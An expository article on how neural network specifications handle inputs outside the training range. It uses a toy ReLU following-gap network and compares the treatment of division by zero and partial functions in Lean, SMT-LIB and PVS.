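# Specifying what a neural network does on inputs outside its training distribution

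## What it means for a network to be undefined at an input

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of simple arithmetic. During training, an algorithm adjusts the constants in that arithmetic until the network's outputs on a set of example inputs are close to the prescribed outputs. The trained network also produces outputs for inputs unlike any of the examples. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs returns "cat" or "dog" even for a photograph of an airplane or a grid of random pixels, because it can do the same arithmetic whatever the numbers represent.

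Calling a network undefined at an input sounds odd, because a network nearly always produces an output, whereas 1/0 has no value. But when the input is a grid of random pixels, there is no right answer and no evidence that the output deserves trust. Researchers who write precise requirements for networks disagree about what, if anything, to require on such inputs.

### Specifications and verifiers

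The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) treats a network as a graph. Input nodes hold the incoming numbers, every other node applies a fixed function to the values it receives, and the output nodes hold the result. A graph with n input nodes and m output nodes defines a function N from Rⁿ to Rᵐ, where Rⁿ is the set of all lists of n real numbers. A 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit is a point in R⁷⁸⁴, and so is any pattern of static of the same size. N is therefore a total function, meaning that it has a value at every point in Rⁿ.

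A specification is a precise statement of what the network must do. It usually has the form

for all x, P(x) implies Q(N(x)).

P is the precondition, which picks out the inputs that the claim covers, and Q is the postcondition, which picks out the acceptable outputs. For instance, P might cover every image within a small distance of one particular photograph of a dog, while Q requires the label "dog". (Researchers call this property local robustness, and they study it more than any other.)

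A verifier is a program that tries to settle such a claim for all the covered inputs at once, whereas an ordinary test checks only one. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a search for a counterexample, an x for which P(x) is true and Q(N(x)) is false. The specification fails if the verifier finds a counterexample and is proved if the verifier establishes that none exists. Recent papers such as *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) use the same definition.

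In this set-up, the verifier receives a network and two formulas, but not the training data. It treats all inputs that satisfy P the same way, whether they resemble thousands of training examples or none. Whoever writes P must include any distinction between those inputs in the formula.

### Inputs that the training data do not reach

The training distribution is the probability distribution that engineers assume their training inputs come from. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the standard procedure, in which engineers search a large class of functions for one with low average error on the training data, then test it on held-out examples from the same distribution. Passing this test supports a claim about average performance on future inputs from that distribution, but not about performance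 on other inputs.

An out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution would produce with negligible probability. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses a stricter definition that covers only regions where the training density is exactly zero.

Inputs can fall outside the training distribution in different ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates covariate shifts, which preserve the label, from semantic shifts, which bring in classes that the network has no label for. If a cat–dog classifier was trained only on photographs, a cartoon of a cat is a covariate shift, and a specification can sensibly require the label "cat" for it. An airplane is a semantic shift, and a specification has no label to require because neither "cat" nor "dog" is correct.

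### The following-gap network

A very small network makes it possible to check all of this by hand. Suppose a driver-assistance system takes the car's speed v, in metres per second, and returns a recommended gap to the car ahead, in metres:

N(v) = ReLU(2v − 10) − ReLU(3v − 90).

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The training speeds ranged from 10 to 30 m/s (36 to 108 km/h). The network is an invented example.

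The gap must be at least the distance the car travels in one second. At v metres per second, that distance is v metres, so the requirement is N(v) ≥ v.

| Speed v (m/s) | Calculation | N(v) (m) | N(v) ≥ v? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 − 0 | 6 | no |
| 10 | 10 − 0 | 10 | yes |
| 30 | 50 − 0 | 50 | yes |
| 40 | 70 − 30 | 40 | yes |
| 60 | 110 − 90 | 20 | no |
| 100 | 190 − 210 | −20 | no |

The first ReLU becomes positive above 5 m/s and the second above 30, so N consists of three straight pieces. It is 0 up to v = 5, then 2v − 10 up to v = 30, then (2v − 10) − (3v − 90) = 80 − v for all higher speeds. On the middle piece, 2v − 10 ≥ v holds exactly when v ≥ 10. On the last piece, 80 − v ≥ v holds exactly when v ≤ 40. The requirement therefore holds for every speed from 10 to 40, which includes speeds up to 10 m/s above the training range. The requirement fails at every speed above 40 or strictly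 between 0 and 10.

A verifier will prove the specification under the precondition "10 ≤ v ≤ 30". If the precondition is widened to "10 ≤ v ≤ 60", the same verifier can return v = 60 as a counterexample, where the network recommends a gap of 20 metres, or a third of a second at that speed. By 100 m/s, the output can no longer be interpreted as a gap.

A network built from ReLUs extends the linear formula of its outermost region forever, as Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactness at Inference*. For N at high speeds that formula is 80 − v, so its output keeps falling after 30 m/s. The linear extension follows from the architecture alone. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) adds the observation that trained ReLU networks' predictions become linear almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. Its theorem covers an idealised case, a two-layer network of infinite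 width trained in infinitesimal steps.

The training data may not help determine which straight line the network follows. A second network, M(v) = ReLU(2v − 10), agrees with N at every speed up to 30 m/s, so no training example or held-out test between 10 and 30 can distinguish them. At 31 m/s, N returns 49 metres and M returns 52. At 60, N returns 20 and M returns 110. M meets the one-second requirement at every speed from 10 upwards, but a training procedure that uses only the data has no basis for choosing M over N.

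D'Amour and colleagues call a procedure underspecified when it could return many functions with equally good held-out performance. They found underspecification in all the working systems they examined, which covered computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Changing something as arbitrary as the random seed altered a system's behaviour on specially designed stress tests but not its held-out scores. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the point through the training objective, which measures error only on in-domain data and so, by definition, does not determine performance elsewhere.

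### Three senses of "defined"

The sentence "N is defined at 60" is true or false depending on what "defined" means, and there are at least three candidates.

- **Computed:** the program returns a value.
- **Specified:** the task fixes a right answer, or at least a set of acceptable ones.
- **Supported:** the training data bear on the input.

At 20 m/s the network is defined in all three senses. At 60 m/s it is computed and specified, since a car at that speed still covers 60 metres in a second, but it is not supported. At −5 m/s it is only computed. The program returns 0, which satisfies N(v) ≥ v, but a speed is never negative, so no gap is correct. An input can also be specified and supported but not computed. If a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its sensor sends the program the text "20 m/s" instead of a number, the program stops with an error, even though the task specifies an answer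 and the training data cover that speed.

Li and colleagues point out that even inputs from the training distribution can be inherently ambiguous, as with a photograph so blurred that no label is correct.

Safety engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions under which a system is designed to work. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's domain, so the task defines no correct answer for it. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the domain and has a correct answer, but the training data provide little evidence for it. They also describe a region where the model failed to learn the sign despite adequate data. *Relating System Safety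 and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) similarly distinguishes "in-domain" inputs, which fit the defined input space, from "in-distribution" ones.

An encoding can allow inputs that have no meaning but that the network still processes. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a yes/no field encoded as 0.0 or 1.0. The network will also process 0.97, which means neither yes nor no.

Of the three senses, support has the least sharp boundary. Speeds of 31 m/s and 60 m/s are both outside the training range, but N and M disagree by 3 metres at 31 m/s and by 90 metres at 60 m/s. Classifying an input as supported or unsupported requires a cutoff that the data do not determine.

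### What logic has to offer

Logicians have long worked with partial functions, which may lack a value at some inputs. In *Foundations*, Avigad (2021) lists the options for handling them in proof assistants (programs that check mathematical proofs), using division by zero as his example. The options fall into three groups.

Totalisation gives a function a value at inputs where it had none. For example, x/0 can be defined as 0, as some unspecified real number, or as a special object that stands for "undefined". The following-gap network already looks like a totalised function, except that nobody chose 20 metres as its value at 60 m/s.

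Type restriction declares the function only on inputs where it has a value, so a checker rejects any other use before the program runs. If N accepted only speeds from 10 to 30, N(60) would be an error in the same way that a missing bracket is.

Partial-term logic allows a well-formed term, such as 1/0, to denote nothing, and it provides rules for reasoning about such terms. Avigad thinks it is reasonable to hold that definedness is basic enough to belong in the logic itself, and he mentions IMPS, a proof assistant that works this way.

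Each treatment can be used only once we know where the function has no value. For division, the rules of arithmetic determine this. For N, somebody must first choose a sense of "defined", because the program computes an output at both 60 and −5, although both are outside the support of the training distribution and −5 also has no right answer.

### The dispute

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a specification should cover only the data manifold, the small part of the input space that a network will actually meet in operation. For inputs outside it, they see "no reason to require any particular behaviour" from the network. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* takes the same view of images, since most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise and nobody cares how a network classifies them. This seems right for noise, or for a speed of −5 m/s, because the task does not determine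 a correct answer that a specification could require.

However, networks do receive unfamiliar inputs, and they produce outputs for them anyway. An early paper on industrial applications, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, treats novel input as an important potential source of error. Li and colleagues consider distribution shift normal for deployed models, and cite images from different hospitals, lane markings in different cities and speech in different accents. Hodge and colleagues add more mundane causes, such as a blurred camera, heavier fog than the designers anticipated, or a program that uses Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit.

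The training data for the following-gap network, N, start at 10 m/s. At 8 m/s, N returns a gap of 6 metres where the task requires 8. The limited training range is a poor excuse for this error, because 8 m/s (about 29 km/h) is an ordinary speed for driving in town.

Some of the disagreement comes down to what the manifold is. On the definition that Cordeiro and colleagues give, 8 m/s is on it, since cars drive at that speed every day, and their argument never licensed anyone to ignore it. But they also report that the manifold mostly has no precise mathematical definition, and that people approximate it with small regions around the training inputs. Under that approximation 8 m/s drops out of the specification. The argument for demanding nothing works for inputs without a right answer, and it does not carry over to inputs that merely lack training data. (Nor do Cordeiro and colleagues apply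 it to every property. Their own survey includes what they call hyper-properties, such as global robustness, which require guarantees for any input whatever.)

A specification can require a warning on inputs for which it requires no particular output. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) write requirements for a network that estimates a helicopter's take-off weight from 14 flight parameters, each sampled at 25 time steps. They hold that nobody can specify the expected output for a given input when a model is fitted to data, so they set a statistical accuracy requirement that the mean error on the test data must stay below 3% of the maximum take-off weight. They also declare a range for each flight parameter, which they may narrow where the data are sparse or the model performs poorly. The component must output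 "validity=True" for inputs inside the declared domain and "validity=False" for inputs outside it, where the specification requires no particular weight. A separate detector for out-of-distribution inputs supplements this range check, because readings can all fall within their ranges and still form a combination absent from the training data.

Hardly anyone proposes demanding correct answers everywhere. The dispute is therefore about whether a specification should record that the model is defined at an input, and whether "defined" should mean computed, specified or supported. The helicopter engineers could write their record as a short list of rules on sensor readings, but many applications have no such list. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the operating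 domain.

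## Division by zero in Lean and SMT-LIB: giving every input a value

Division is the usual example of totalisation because x/y is clearly undefined when y is 0 and defined everywhere else. Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians, sets x/0 = 0. SMT-LIB, the standard input language for a family of automatic solvers, also gives x/0 a value but does not specify which one.

### A fixed value in Lean

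Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, defines division for every pair of real numbers by setting the result to 0 when the divisor is 0. It also sets the square root of a negative number to 0, and its subtraction on the natural numbers stops at 0, so that 2 − 3 = 0, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. Arthan (2015) notes in *Adventures in Formalization 4* that Isabelle, HOL4 and HOL Light also set the inverse of 0 to 0. Arthan was replying to a contributor to a logic mailing list who had written that these three systems leave the value undefined and that many people in the field would be disgusted by 1/0 = 0.

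The equation 1/0 = 0 looks as if it should lead straight to a contradiction. Multiply both sides by 0, and the left side becomes 1 while the right side stays 0. But the left side becomes 1 only if multiplying by 0 cancels dividing by 0, and Lean's theorem about cancelling has a hypothesis:

for all real numbers a and b, if b ≠ 0, then (a/b) · b = a.

Textbooks allow the expression a/b only when b ≠ 0. Lean allows it for every b and makes b ≠ 0 a hypothesis of the theorem for cancelling b, so a user must prove that b is not 0 before cancelling it.

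A general result in logic explains why defining division by zero this way cannot introduce a contradiction. Avigad states that if a first-order theory proves that for every x and y exactly one z satisfies some formula, then adding a function symbol for that z lets us prove nothing new in the old vocabulary. Lean's division meets this condition, because for each x and y exactly one z satisfies "either y ≠ 0 and z · y = x, or y = 0 and z = 0". Any statement that doesn't mention division but can be proved using it can therefore also be proved without it.

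### An open value in SMT-LIB

An SMT solver takes a formula with unknowns and searches for values that make it true. It returns "sat" if it finds some and "unsat" if it proves that none exist. To prove a claim, a user checks that the solver returns "unsat" for the claim's negation.

The SMT-LIB standard, as quoted in the forum thread *is division by zero included in qf nra*, defines division as a total function that agrees with ordinary division when the divisor is not zero and can take any value when it is zero. Jovanović (2026), in *Nonlinear Arithmetic with SMTLIB Division is Undecidable*, writes this as a single axiom: if y ≠ 0, then x = (x/y) · y. Lean has the same statement as its cancellation theorem, but in SMT-LIB it is the only constraint on division.

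The solver may therefore pick any value for division by zero that makes the formula true. In *y 1 x x 0 satisfiable in the reals*, Staple considers the constraints x = 0 and y = 1/x. The solvers Z3 and CVC4 both return "sat". Mathematica, a program for symbolic mathematics, finds no solution to the equivalent problem, which Staple thinks is the better-justified answer.

| Statement | Lean | SMT-LIB |
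|---|---|---|
| 1/0 = 1/0 | provable | provable |
| 1/0 = 0 | provable | neither it nor its negation is provable |
| 1/0 = 2/0 | provable | neither it nor its negation is provable |
| (1/0) · 0 = 1 | its negation is provable | its negation is provable |

SMT-LIB leaves the value of 1/0 open, so a solver can satisfy 1/0 = 0 by choosing 0, or 1/0 ≠ 0 by choosing 5. The equation 1/0 = 1/0 holds under every choice, because a function returns the same result for the same arguments. The equation 1/0 = 2/0 can be true or false, because the solver may choose a separate value for each numerator. Tjark W. makes the same point about SMT-LIB's division of binary numbers in a 2014 post to a solver competition's discussion list. The last statement is false in both systems because any number times 0 is 0.

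Lean and SMT-LIB both depart from ordinary mathematical usage by giving 1/0 a value. In a message reproduced in *Sugared ZFC Formalization/2* (2018), Lawrence Paulson observes that in ordinary mathematical thinking both 1/0 = 1/0 and 1/0 ≠ 1/0 are meaningless, whereas most proof assistants make the first true.

Leaving the value open has a surprising cost. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers built from polynomial equations and inequalities. Jovanović proves that no algorithm can do this once SMT-LIB's division joins the language. His proof treats x/0 as an unknown function f of x and imposes two constraints on it:

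- f(x + 1) = f(x) + 1 for every x
- f(x) = 0 whenever 0 ≤ x < 1

Only the function that rounds x down to a whole number satisfies both. The equation a/0 = a then holds exactly when a is a whole number, so a formula about real numbers can encode any polynomial equation over the integers. No algorithm can decide whether such equations have solutions, which was the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. This result does not apply to most of the standard test problems, because they divide only by constants.

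Setting x/0 = 0 removes the difficulty, because every division then splits into a case where the divisor is 0 and a case where it is not, and multiplying out leaves only polynomials. Arthan gives the needs of decision procedures as the main justification for the fixed value in Isabelle and related systems. Jovanović lists a fixed value as one possible remedy for SMT-LIB, though someone would have to choose the value.

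SMT-LIB already specifies a value for division by zero on bit-vectors, the fixed-length strings of 0s and 1s that processors compute with. In 2014 the result was still open. Tjark W. (2014) defended this from the user's side in *benchmarks involving divide by zero*, arguing that hardware and programming languages may leave the result undefined, and that an open value was the closest SMT-LIB could come to modelling that. The standard changed three years later, when Barrett (2017) announced in *QF_BV and division by zero* that dividing a bit-vector by zero now returns a string of 1s.

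### The case for filling the gap

The best-known defence of Lean's convention is a list of questions and answers on division by zero that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published in 2020. His standard example of its convenience, which he repeats in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), a record of discussions among Lean users, is the law

(a + b)/c = a/c + b/c.

Lean's version needs no hypothesis about c, because at c = 0 both sides are 0. In the same discussion, Sébastien Gouëzel cites the rule for changing variables in an integral. Lean defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0, so the rule holds for such functions too, and users can apply it without checking integrability first.

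The alternative is to require a proof at every division. In another discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jireh Loreaux illustrates this with a form of division that accepts only divisors known to be nonzero. Writing 1 divided by (2/3 + 4/5) then requires a proof, inside the expression, that 2/3 + 4/5 is not zero. Loreaux offered a trick to make this "slightly less painful" but doubted whether even that belonged in the library.

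A contributor to *Division and Mod by 0*, a thread among users of the proof assistant Coq, argues that a theorem about extended division gives more information than the ordinary one, because if a formula about x/y has no condition on y, Coq has checked it for y = 0 too. This is correct, but the extra information is about the value the library's authors chose for x/0, which doesn't help a reader who wants to know about ordinary division.

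Leaving the value open avoids that problem. David Gries and Fred Schneider argued for this approach in 1995 under the name "underspecification". *A Completeness Proof for A Regular Predicate Logic with Undefined Truth Value* (Valmari and Hella, 2023) quotes their explanation that x/0 could be 2.4 or any other real number: "we simply don't say what it is." Nobody can then prove a theorem that depends on one particular filler value. A version of Avigad's result about new function symbols covers this case. In classical logic, it requires only that at least one z satisfies the formula, so an open value is as safe from contradiction as a fixed one.

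### Theorems that are true of the filler value

Valmari and Hella accept that underspecification works well for proving programs correct. Their own interest is in software for teaching mathematics, and there it goes wrong. Consider the equation

1/x − x = 1/(2x).

The equation 1/x − x = 1/(2x) has two solutions, the numbers whose square is 1/2. But if x = 0, then 2x is also 0 and the equation becomes 1/0 − 0 = 1/0, which is true whatever value 1/0 has, so software that follows SMT-LIB would have to accept 0 as a solution. Lean gives the same result because it defines 1/0 as 0, and 0 − 0 = 0. In both systems, "0 solves this equation" is a correct theorem about the totalised function, but it is false of division as pupils learn it.

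A filler value can also make a true claim false. *Maestro* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write Lean proofs, describes a competition problem about a power series f whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. The problem is to prove that if f(2/3) = 3/2, then f(1/2) is irrational. The Lean translation has "f 1/2" without brackets, which means f(1) divided by 2. At 1 the series adds up infinitely many 1s and diverges, and Lean assigns a divergent sum the value 0. The agents therefore had to prove that 0/2 is irrational, and they proved the statement false instead. They refuted 22 benchmark statements in total, most of which had errors of many kinds in the formalisation rather than in the underlying mathematics.

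Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how often Lean statements leave room for such mistakes. They wrote programs that check a statement for risky operations. When a checker finds a/b, it tries to prove b ≠ 0 from the statement's hypotheses and issues a warning if it fails. They ran the checkers on 13 released versions of five problem collections that researchers use to test AI provers, with 10,318 statements in total. The checkers issued 4,833 warnings, including 1,518 about division by zero, 796 about subtraction that may stop at 0, and 540 about functions such as the square root outside their usual domain.

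Many of the 13 versions are near copies, so the totals count some faults several times. The figures for a single collection are easier to interpret. FormalMath's 5,560 problems produced 1,127 warnings about division, about one for every five problems.

A warning may be a false alarm if the condition is present in a form that the checker misses. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 warnings by hand, all from a collection called ProverBench, and judged 42 of them to be real. Even then the missing condition may do no harm, just as it does none in (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c. Only 398 of the 4,833 findings come with a machine-checked certificate that something is wrong, and these include faults that have nothing to do with filler values, such as hypotheses that contradict each other. The study is good evidence that people and language models often write Lean statements without the conditions that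 Lean's conventions call for. It does not give a rate at which the resulting theorems are wrong. (Nor does it count human and machine translations separately, although the paper remarks that language models produce most benchmarks.)

In one example from Ammanamanchi and colleagues, a problem defines P = t² − 12t + 180 for whole numbers t from 1 to 6 and asks when P = 160. The answer is t = 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The Lean version declares t a natural number, so 4 − 24 becomes 0 and P is 180, which means no human or AI prover can prove the answer correct. In a separate test, the researchers gave two AI provers 20 problems with certified faults, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved 3 and the other solved 2.

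Lean users can avoid filler values. An example in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) defines a partial division that carries the condition y ≠ 0 and a partial square root that carries the condition that its argument is not negative. Lean can then prove that √(x/(x − 1)) has a value exactly when x ≤ 0 or x > 1. This condition on x is a definedness predicate, meaning that it holds exactly where mathematics specifies an answer. Lean users disagree about whether ordinary mathematics needs such a predicate. Riccardo Brasca holds that a function has a value everywhere in its domain, and James Hanson replies that mathematicians call things undefined all the time.

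### The following-gap network outside 10 to 30

Suppose an engineer decides that the following-gap network N has a value only at speeds from 10 to 30 m/s, where it has training data. The engineer can then give N a value at every other speed in the same way that Lean or SMT-LIB gives division by zero a value. The engineer can also clamp the input, a method with no counterpart in division by zero. The program then replaces any speed below 10 m/s with 10 and any speed above 30 m/s with 30 before running the network. The gap in metres must still be at least the speed in metres per second.

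| Treatment outside 10 to 30 | Gap at 8 m/s | Gap at 60 m/s | Positive speeds that meet the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (N as trained) | 6 | 20 | 10 to 40 |
| Filler value 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 to 30 |
| Filler value 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | all up to 1000 |
| Clamped input | 10 | 50 | all up to 50 |
| Unspecified value | open | open | provable only for 10 to 30 |

At 60 m/s, the requirement fails with a filler value of 0, because 0 is less than 60, and holds with a filler value of 1000. With clamping, the network receives 30 and returns 50, which is enough for speeds up to 50 m/s but not above that. Clamping also happens to fix the fault at 8 m/s, where the network now receives 10 and returns 10.

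If the value of N(60) is unspecified, N(60) ≥ 60 can be neither proved nor disproved, just like 1/0 = 0 when division by zero is unspecified. It is true if N(60) is 70 and false if N(60) is 0. A solver asked about all speeds from 10 to 60 would report a counterexample consisting of a speed, such as 60, and a gap that the solver assigned to it. The engineer could still prove N(60) = N(60), but this holds for any function, even though it might be mistaken for a guarantee of consistent behaviour.

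The verdict at 60 thus depends entirely on the totalisation. Under the precondition "10 ≤ v ≤ 30", all five rows agree, which is the argument for Lean's habit of putting the condition into the theorem. The danger lies in forgetting the condition. With filler value 1000, an engineer who writes "10 ≤ v ≤ 100" by mistake will receive a valid proof, and for every speed above 30 it will be a proof about the number 1000. A checker like the one that Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote could catch this by looking for each N(t) in the specification and trying to prove that t lies between 10 and 30. (The proof assistant PVS generates such proof obligations automatically.)

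### A network's values are already there

A library that sets 1/0 to 0 contradicts no earlier value, but N already returns 20 metres at 60 m/s. A proof about N with filler value 1000 is about a different function, and the car will still receive 20 metres unless somebody changes the program. Wayne's *divide by zero* defends 1/0 = 0 as mathematically consistent but warns that what is good for a theorem prover may not be good for a programming language. A network is a program, so its specification has to describe the values it returns.

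Engineers can change the program to clamp its inputs, as some controllers do. The clamped row in the table then describes the real system. The gap of 50 metres at 60 m/s becomes a deliberate choice, but it is still 10 metres too short.

Lean's users can look up the value of 1/0, and the library's developers can defend that value because it keeps certain laws simple. But nobody chose the 20 metres, which resulted from constants that training had fitted to speeds between 10 and 30.

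Arithmetic also has no correct value for 1/0, so a filler value cannot be wrong. At 60 m/s, however, the driving task requires a gap of at least 60 metres, so 0 and 20 are both wrong. The closest analogue to 1/0 is a negative speed, for which the task specifies nothing. N returns 0 for negative speeds, so a verifier will prove that N(v) ≥ v for all speeds from −10 to −1. The theorem is correct, but the task gives those outputs no meaning.

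### Networks formalised in Lean

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for defining neural networks in Lean, running them and proving theorems about them. A network there is a total function from tensors (arrays of numbers with a fixed shape) to tensors. The shape is part of the type, so Lean rejects a program that passes a layer an array of the wrong shape. The type does not record which values the training data cover, so N(20) and N(60) would be equally well formed.

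The theorems state the restrictions on values. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the Lean checker certified 318 of 360 test inputs as robust, meaning that changing each feature by up to 0.02 cannot alter the correct label. Each certificate covers only the small region around one test input.

The framework treats at least one partial operation much as Lean's library treats division. Training needs derivatives, but ReLU has none at 0, where its graph has a corner. The program uses a fixed convention at such corners, and the theorem that it computes the true derivative has extra conditions for them. N has a corner at 30 m/s, the edge of its training range, where its slope changes from 2 to −1 and it has no derivative. The program returns a slope of 2 there if the convention takes ReLU's slope at 0 to be 0, and −1 if the convention takes it to be 1.

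Real networks compute with rounded numbers called floating-point numbers. In the usual standard for these, 1/0 is infinity and 0/0 is NaN ("not a number"), whereas Lean's real numbers give 0 for both. Suppose a network rescales its input by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. If all the input values are equal, this computes 0/0. The result is 0 in a Lean proof about real numbers but NaN in the running program, where NaN ≥ v is false for every v.

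George and colleagues let the user interpret the same network over exact real numbers or over a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic that includes NaN and infinity. They had to build this model because Lean's built-in floating-point numbers were opaque to its proof checker. That limitation may be temporary, since *FloatLib* (2026), on verified floating-point arithmetic in Lean, cites logical models of these numbers in Lean 4.34.0. George and colleagues then prove that the basic operations of their model agree with those of a simpler one, which computes each result in the real numbers and rounds it. The proof covers only runs in which every value is finite, a condition with the same role as b ≠ 0 in the cancellation theorem. Applying a result about real numbers to the floating-point model therefore requires first showing that no NaN, infinity or overflow occurs during the run.

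## Predicate subtypes in PVS: ruling inputs out by type

Lean accepts 1/0 as an expression and requires a nonzero divisor in its theorems about division. PVS, a proof assistant from SRI International, makes this a requirement of division itself, so 1/0 is a type error, like adding a number to a truth value.

Rushby, Owre and Shankar (1998), in *Subtypes for Specifications*, describe the mechanism, which they call predicate subtyping. A type in PVS is a set of values, and a predicate subtype is the part of a type that satisfies some condition. The natural numbers, for example, are the integers with the condition "at least 0". PVS gives division the type

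[real, nonzero_real → real],

where nonzero_real is the subtype {x: real | x ≠ 0}. Division is then a total function, because it has a value for every pair of inputs that its type allows.

### How an earlier "if" settles a proof obligation

When a user writes a/b, ordinary type checking may establish only that b is a real number. PVS then generates a proof obligation, called a type-correctness condition, which states that b is not 0. Rushby and colleagues work through this theorem:

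for all real numbers x and y, if x ≠ y, then (x − y)/(y − x) = −1.

Taken alone, the division would require y − x ≠ 0 for all x and y, which is false when both are 3. But when both are 3, the "if" part is false too, and the theorem holds whatever the division returns. PVS therefore reads the formula from left to right and adds each condition it has passed to the obligations that come later. The obligation it generates is

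for all real numbers x and y, if x ≠ y, then y − x ≠ 0.

This is easy to prove, since y − x = 0 would mean y = x. An if-then-else expression works the same way. In "if y = x then 0 else 1/(y − x)", the obligation for the division includes the assumption that y ≠ x.

Because PVS reads formulas from left to right, it can treat logically equivalent formulas differently, which is a drawback. It accepts "x = y or (x − y)/(y − x) = −1", but if the user swaps the two halves, it generates an unprovable obligation. Rushby and colleagues considered accepting a formula when either order worked, but decided against it for simplicity and speed.

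They also give an example where reordering doesn't help. The function subp(i, j) computes i − j by counting up from j until it reaches i, so it never finishes if j is larger than i. Its PVS type therefore requires j ≤ i. The example claims that, for all natural numbers i and j, either subp(i, j) = i − j or subp(j, i) = j − i. At least one of the two calls always finishes with the right answer, and the claim is true under some treatments of partial functions. PVS rejects it because one of the calls violates the type requirement whenever i and j differ.

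In return, the obligations expose mistakes. If a user declares a function without defining it, PVS generates an obligation to prove that some function of that type exists. Rushby and colleagues use this to catch a faulty "max" function, meant to return the largest element of any nonempty set of natural numbers. No such function exists, because the set of all natural numbers has no largest element. They also relay a claim that a similar check for Z, another specification language, had found errors in every specification examined.

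### Why no algorithm can check every type

In most programming languages, type checking always ends with a yes or a no. This isn't guaranteed in PVS, because a type can include any condition. Shankar and Owre (1999) mention types for the prime numbers and for order-preserving maps, and a type with no elements.

The subtype of nonzero numbers is enough to make typechecking in PVS undecidable. If p is a polynomial with integer coefficients and integer variables, the expression 1/p is well typed exactly when p is never 0. No algorithm can decide this for every such p. This follows from the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, which Jovanović also used for SMT-LIB's division.

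PVS proves many obligations automatically, including those in linear arithmetic, and leaves the rest to the user. The user can postpone a proof, but PVS then marks the affected theorems as incomplete.

Networks built from ReLUs are easier to check in principle, because an algorithm can always decide whether they satisfy linear conditions on their inputs and outputs. However, Cordeiro and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

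### The following-gap network with a typed input

Suppose an engineer declares the following-gap network N only on the speeds in its training range:

trained_speed = {v: real | 10 ≤ v and v ≤ 30}

N: [trained_speed → real]

N(20) generates the obligation 10 ≤ 20 ≤ 30, which PVS can prove immediately. N(60) generates 10 ≤ 60 ≤ 30, which is false, so N(60) is not a well-formed expression. Any statement that contains N(60) is also ill-formed, including N(60) = N(60), which was provable when N(60) had an unspecified value.

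The type also catches the mistake that was dangerous when the filler value was 1000. If an engineer accidentally writes "10 ≤ v ≤ 100", PVS now generates an obligation to prove that every speed from 10 to 100 lies between 10 and 30. This can't be proved, because 31 is outside that range.

The engineer must still choose which sense of "defined" the type expresses.

| Declared input type | N(20) | N(60) | N(−5) | Does N(v) ≥ v hold for the whole type? |
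|---|---|---|---|---|
| All real numbers (computed) | allowed | allowed | allowed | no |
| v ≥ 0 (specified) | allowed | allowed | type error | no |
| 10 ≤ v ≤ 30 (supported) | allowed | type error | type error | yes |

The requirement holds only for the narrowest type, but that type also rules out 8 m/s, an ordinary speed in town at which the network's answer is wrong. A specification of N that uses this type cannot express that fault.

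The requirement can go into a type as well. The engineer can declare that N takes a trained speed v and returns a value of type {g: real | g ≥ v}. Given the formula for N, PVS then generates this obligation:

for all v from 10 to 30, ReLU(2v − 10) − ReLU(3v − 90) ≥ v.

This is the problem a network verifier solves, with the precondition as the input type and the postcondition as the output type, so type-checking N is the same task as proving it correct.

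Types can expose an impossible requirement before anyone trains a network. Suppose the engineer declares N without a formula, for speeds v up to 60 m/s, and requires a gap of at least v metres but at most 50 metres. PVS then requires a proof that such a function exists. No proof is possible, because at 60 m/s the gap would have to be at least 60 metres and at most 50.

### When the speed comes from a sensor

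On the road, the speed is a sensor reading s, and its type guarantees only that s is a real number. The call N(s) therefore generates an obligation to prove that every real number lies between 10 and 30. Nobody can prove this, and no fact about the car will help, because the car sometimes drives at 8 m/s.

The engineer could declare that the sensor returns a trained speed. The obligation disappears, but the declaration is false. An explicit test is better:

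if 10 ≤ s and s ≤ 30 then N(s) else fallback(s).

The call to N is now well typed because the test comes before it, but if the whole expression must return at least s metres, the fallback must do so at every speed outside the range. A constant gap of 50 metres fails at 60 m/s. Clamping the speed before the call also makes the call well typed, but it fails at 60 m/s too. A fallback of s metres passes, but it applies the one-second rule directly without using the network. The engineer could also return a warning instead of a gap, as the helicopter weight estimator does with "validity=False", if the output type allows warnings.

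The PVS library function "extend" widens a function's domain by returning a default value outside the original type, which is a form of totalisation. Rushby and colleagues point out that PVS cannot in general insert "extend" automatically, because somebody has to supply the default. Type restriction therefore still requires the engineer to choose a value for unfamiliar inputs, but it makes them write that choice into the program, where a reader can find it.

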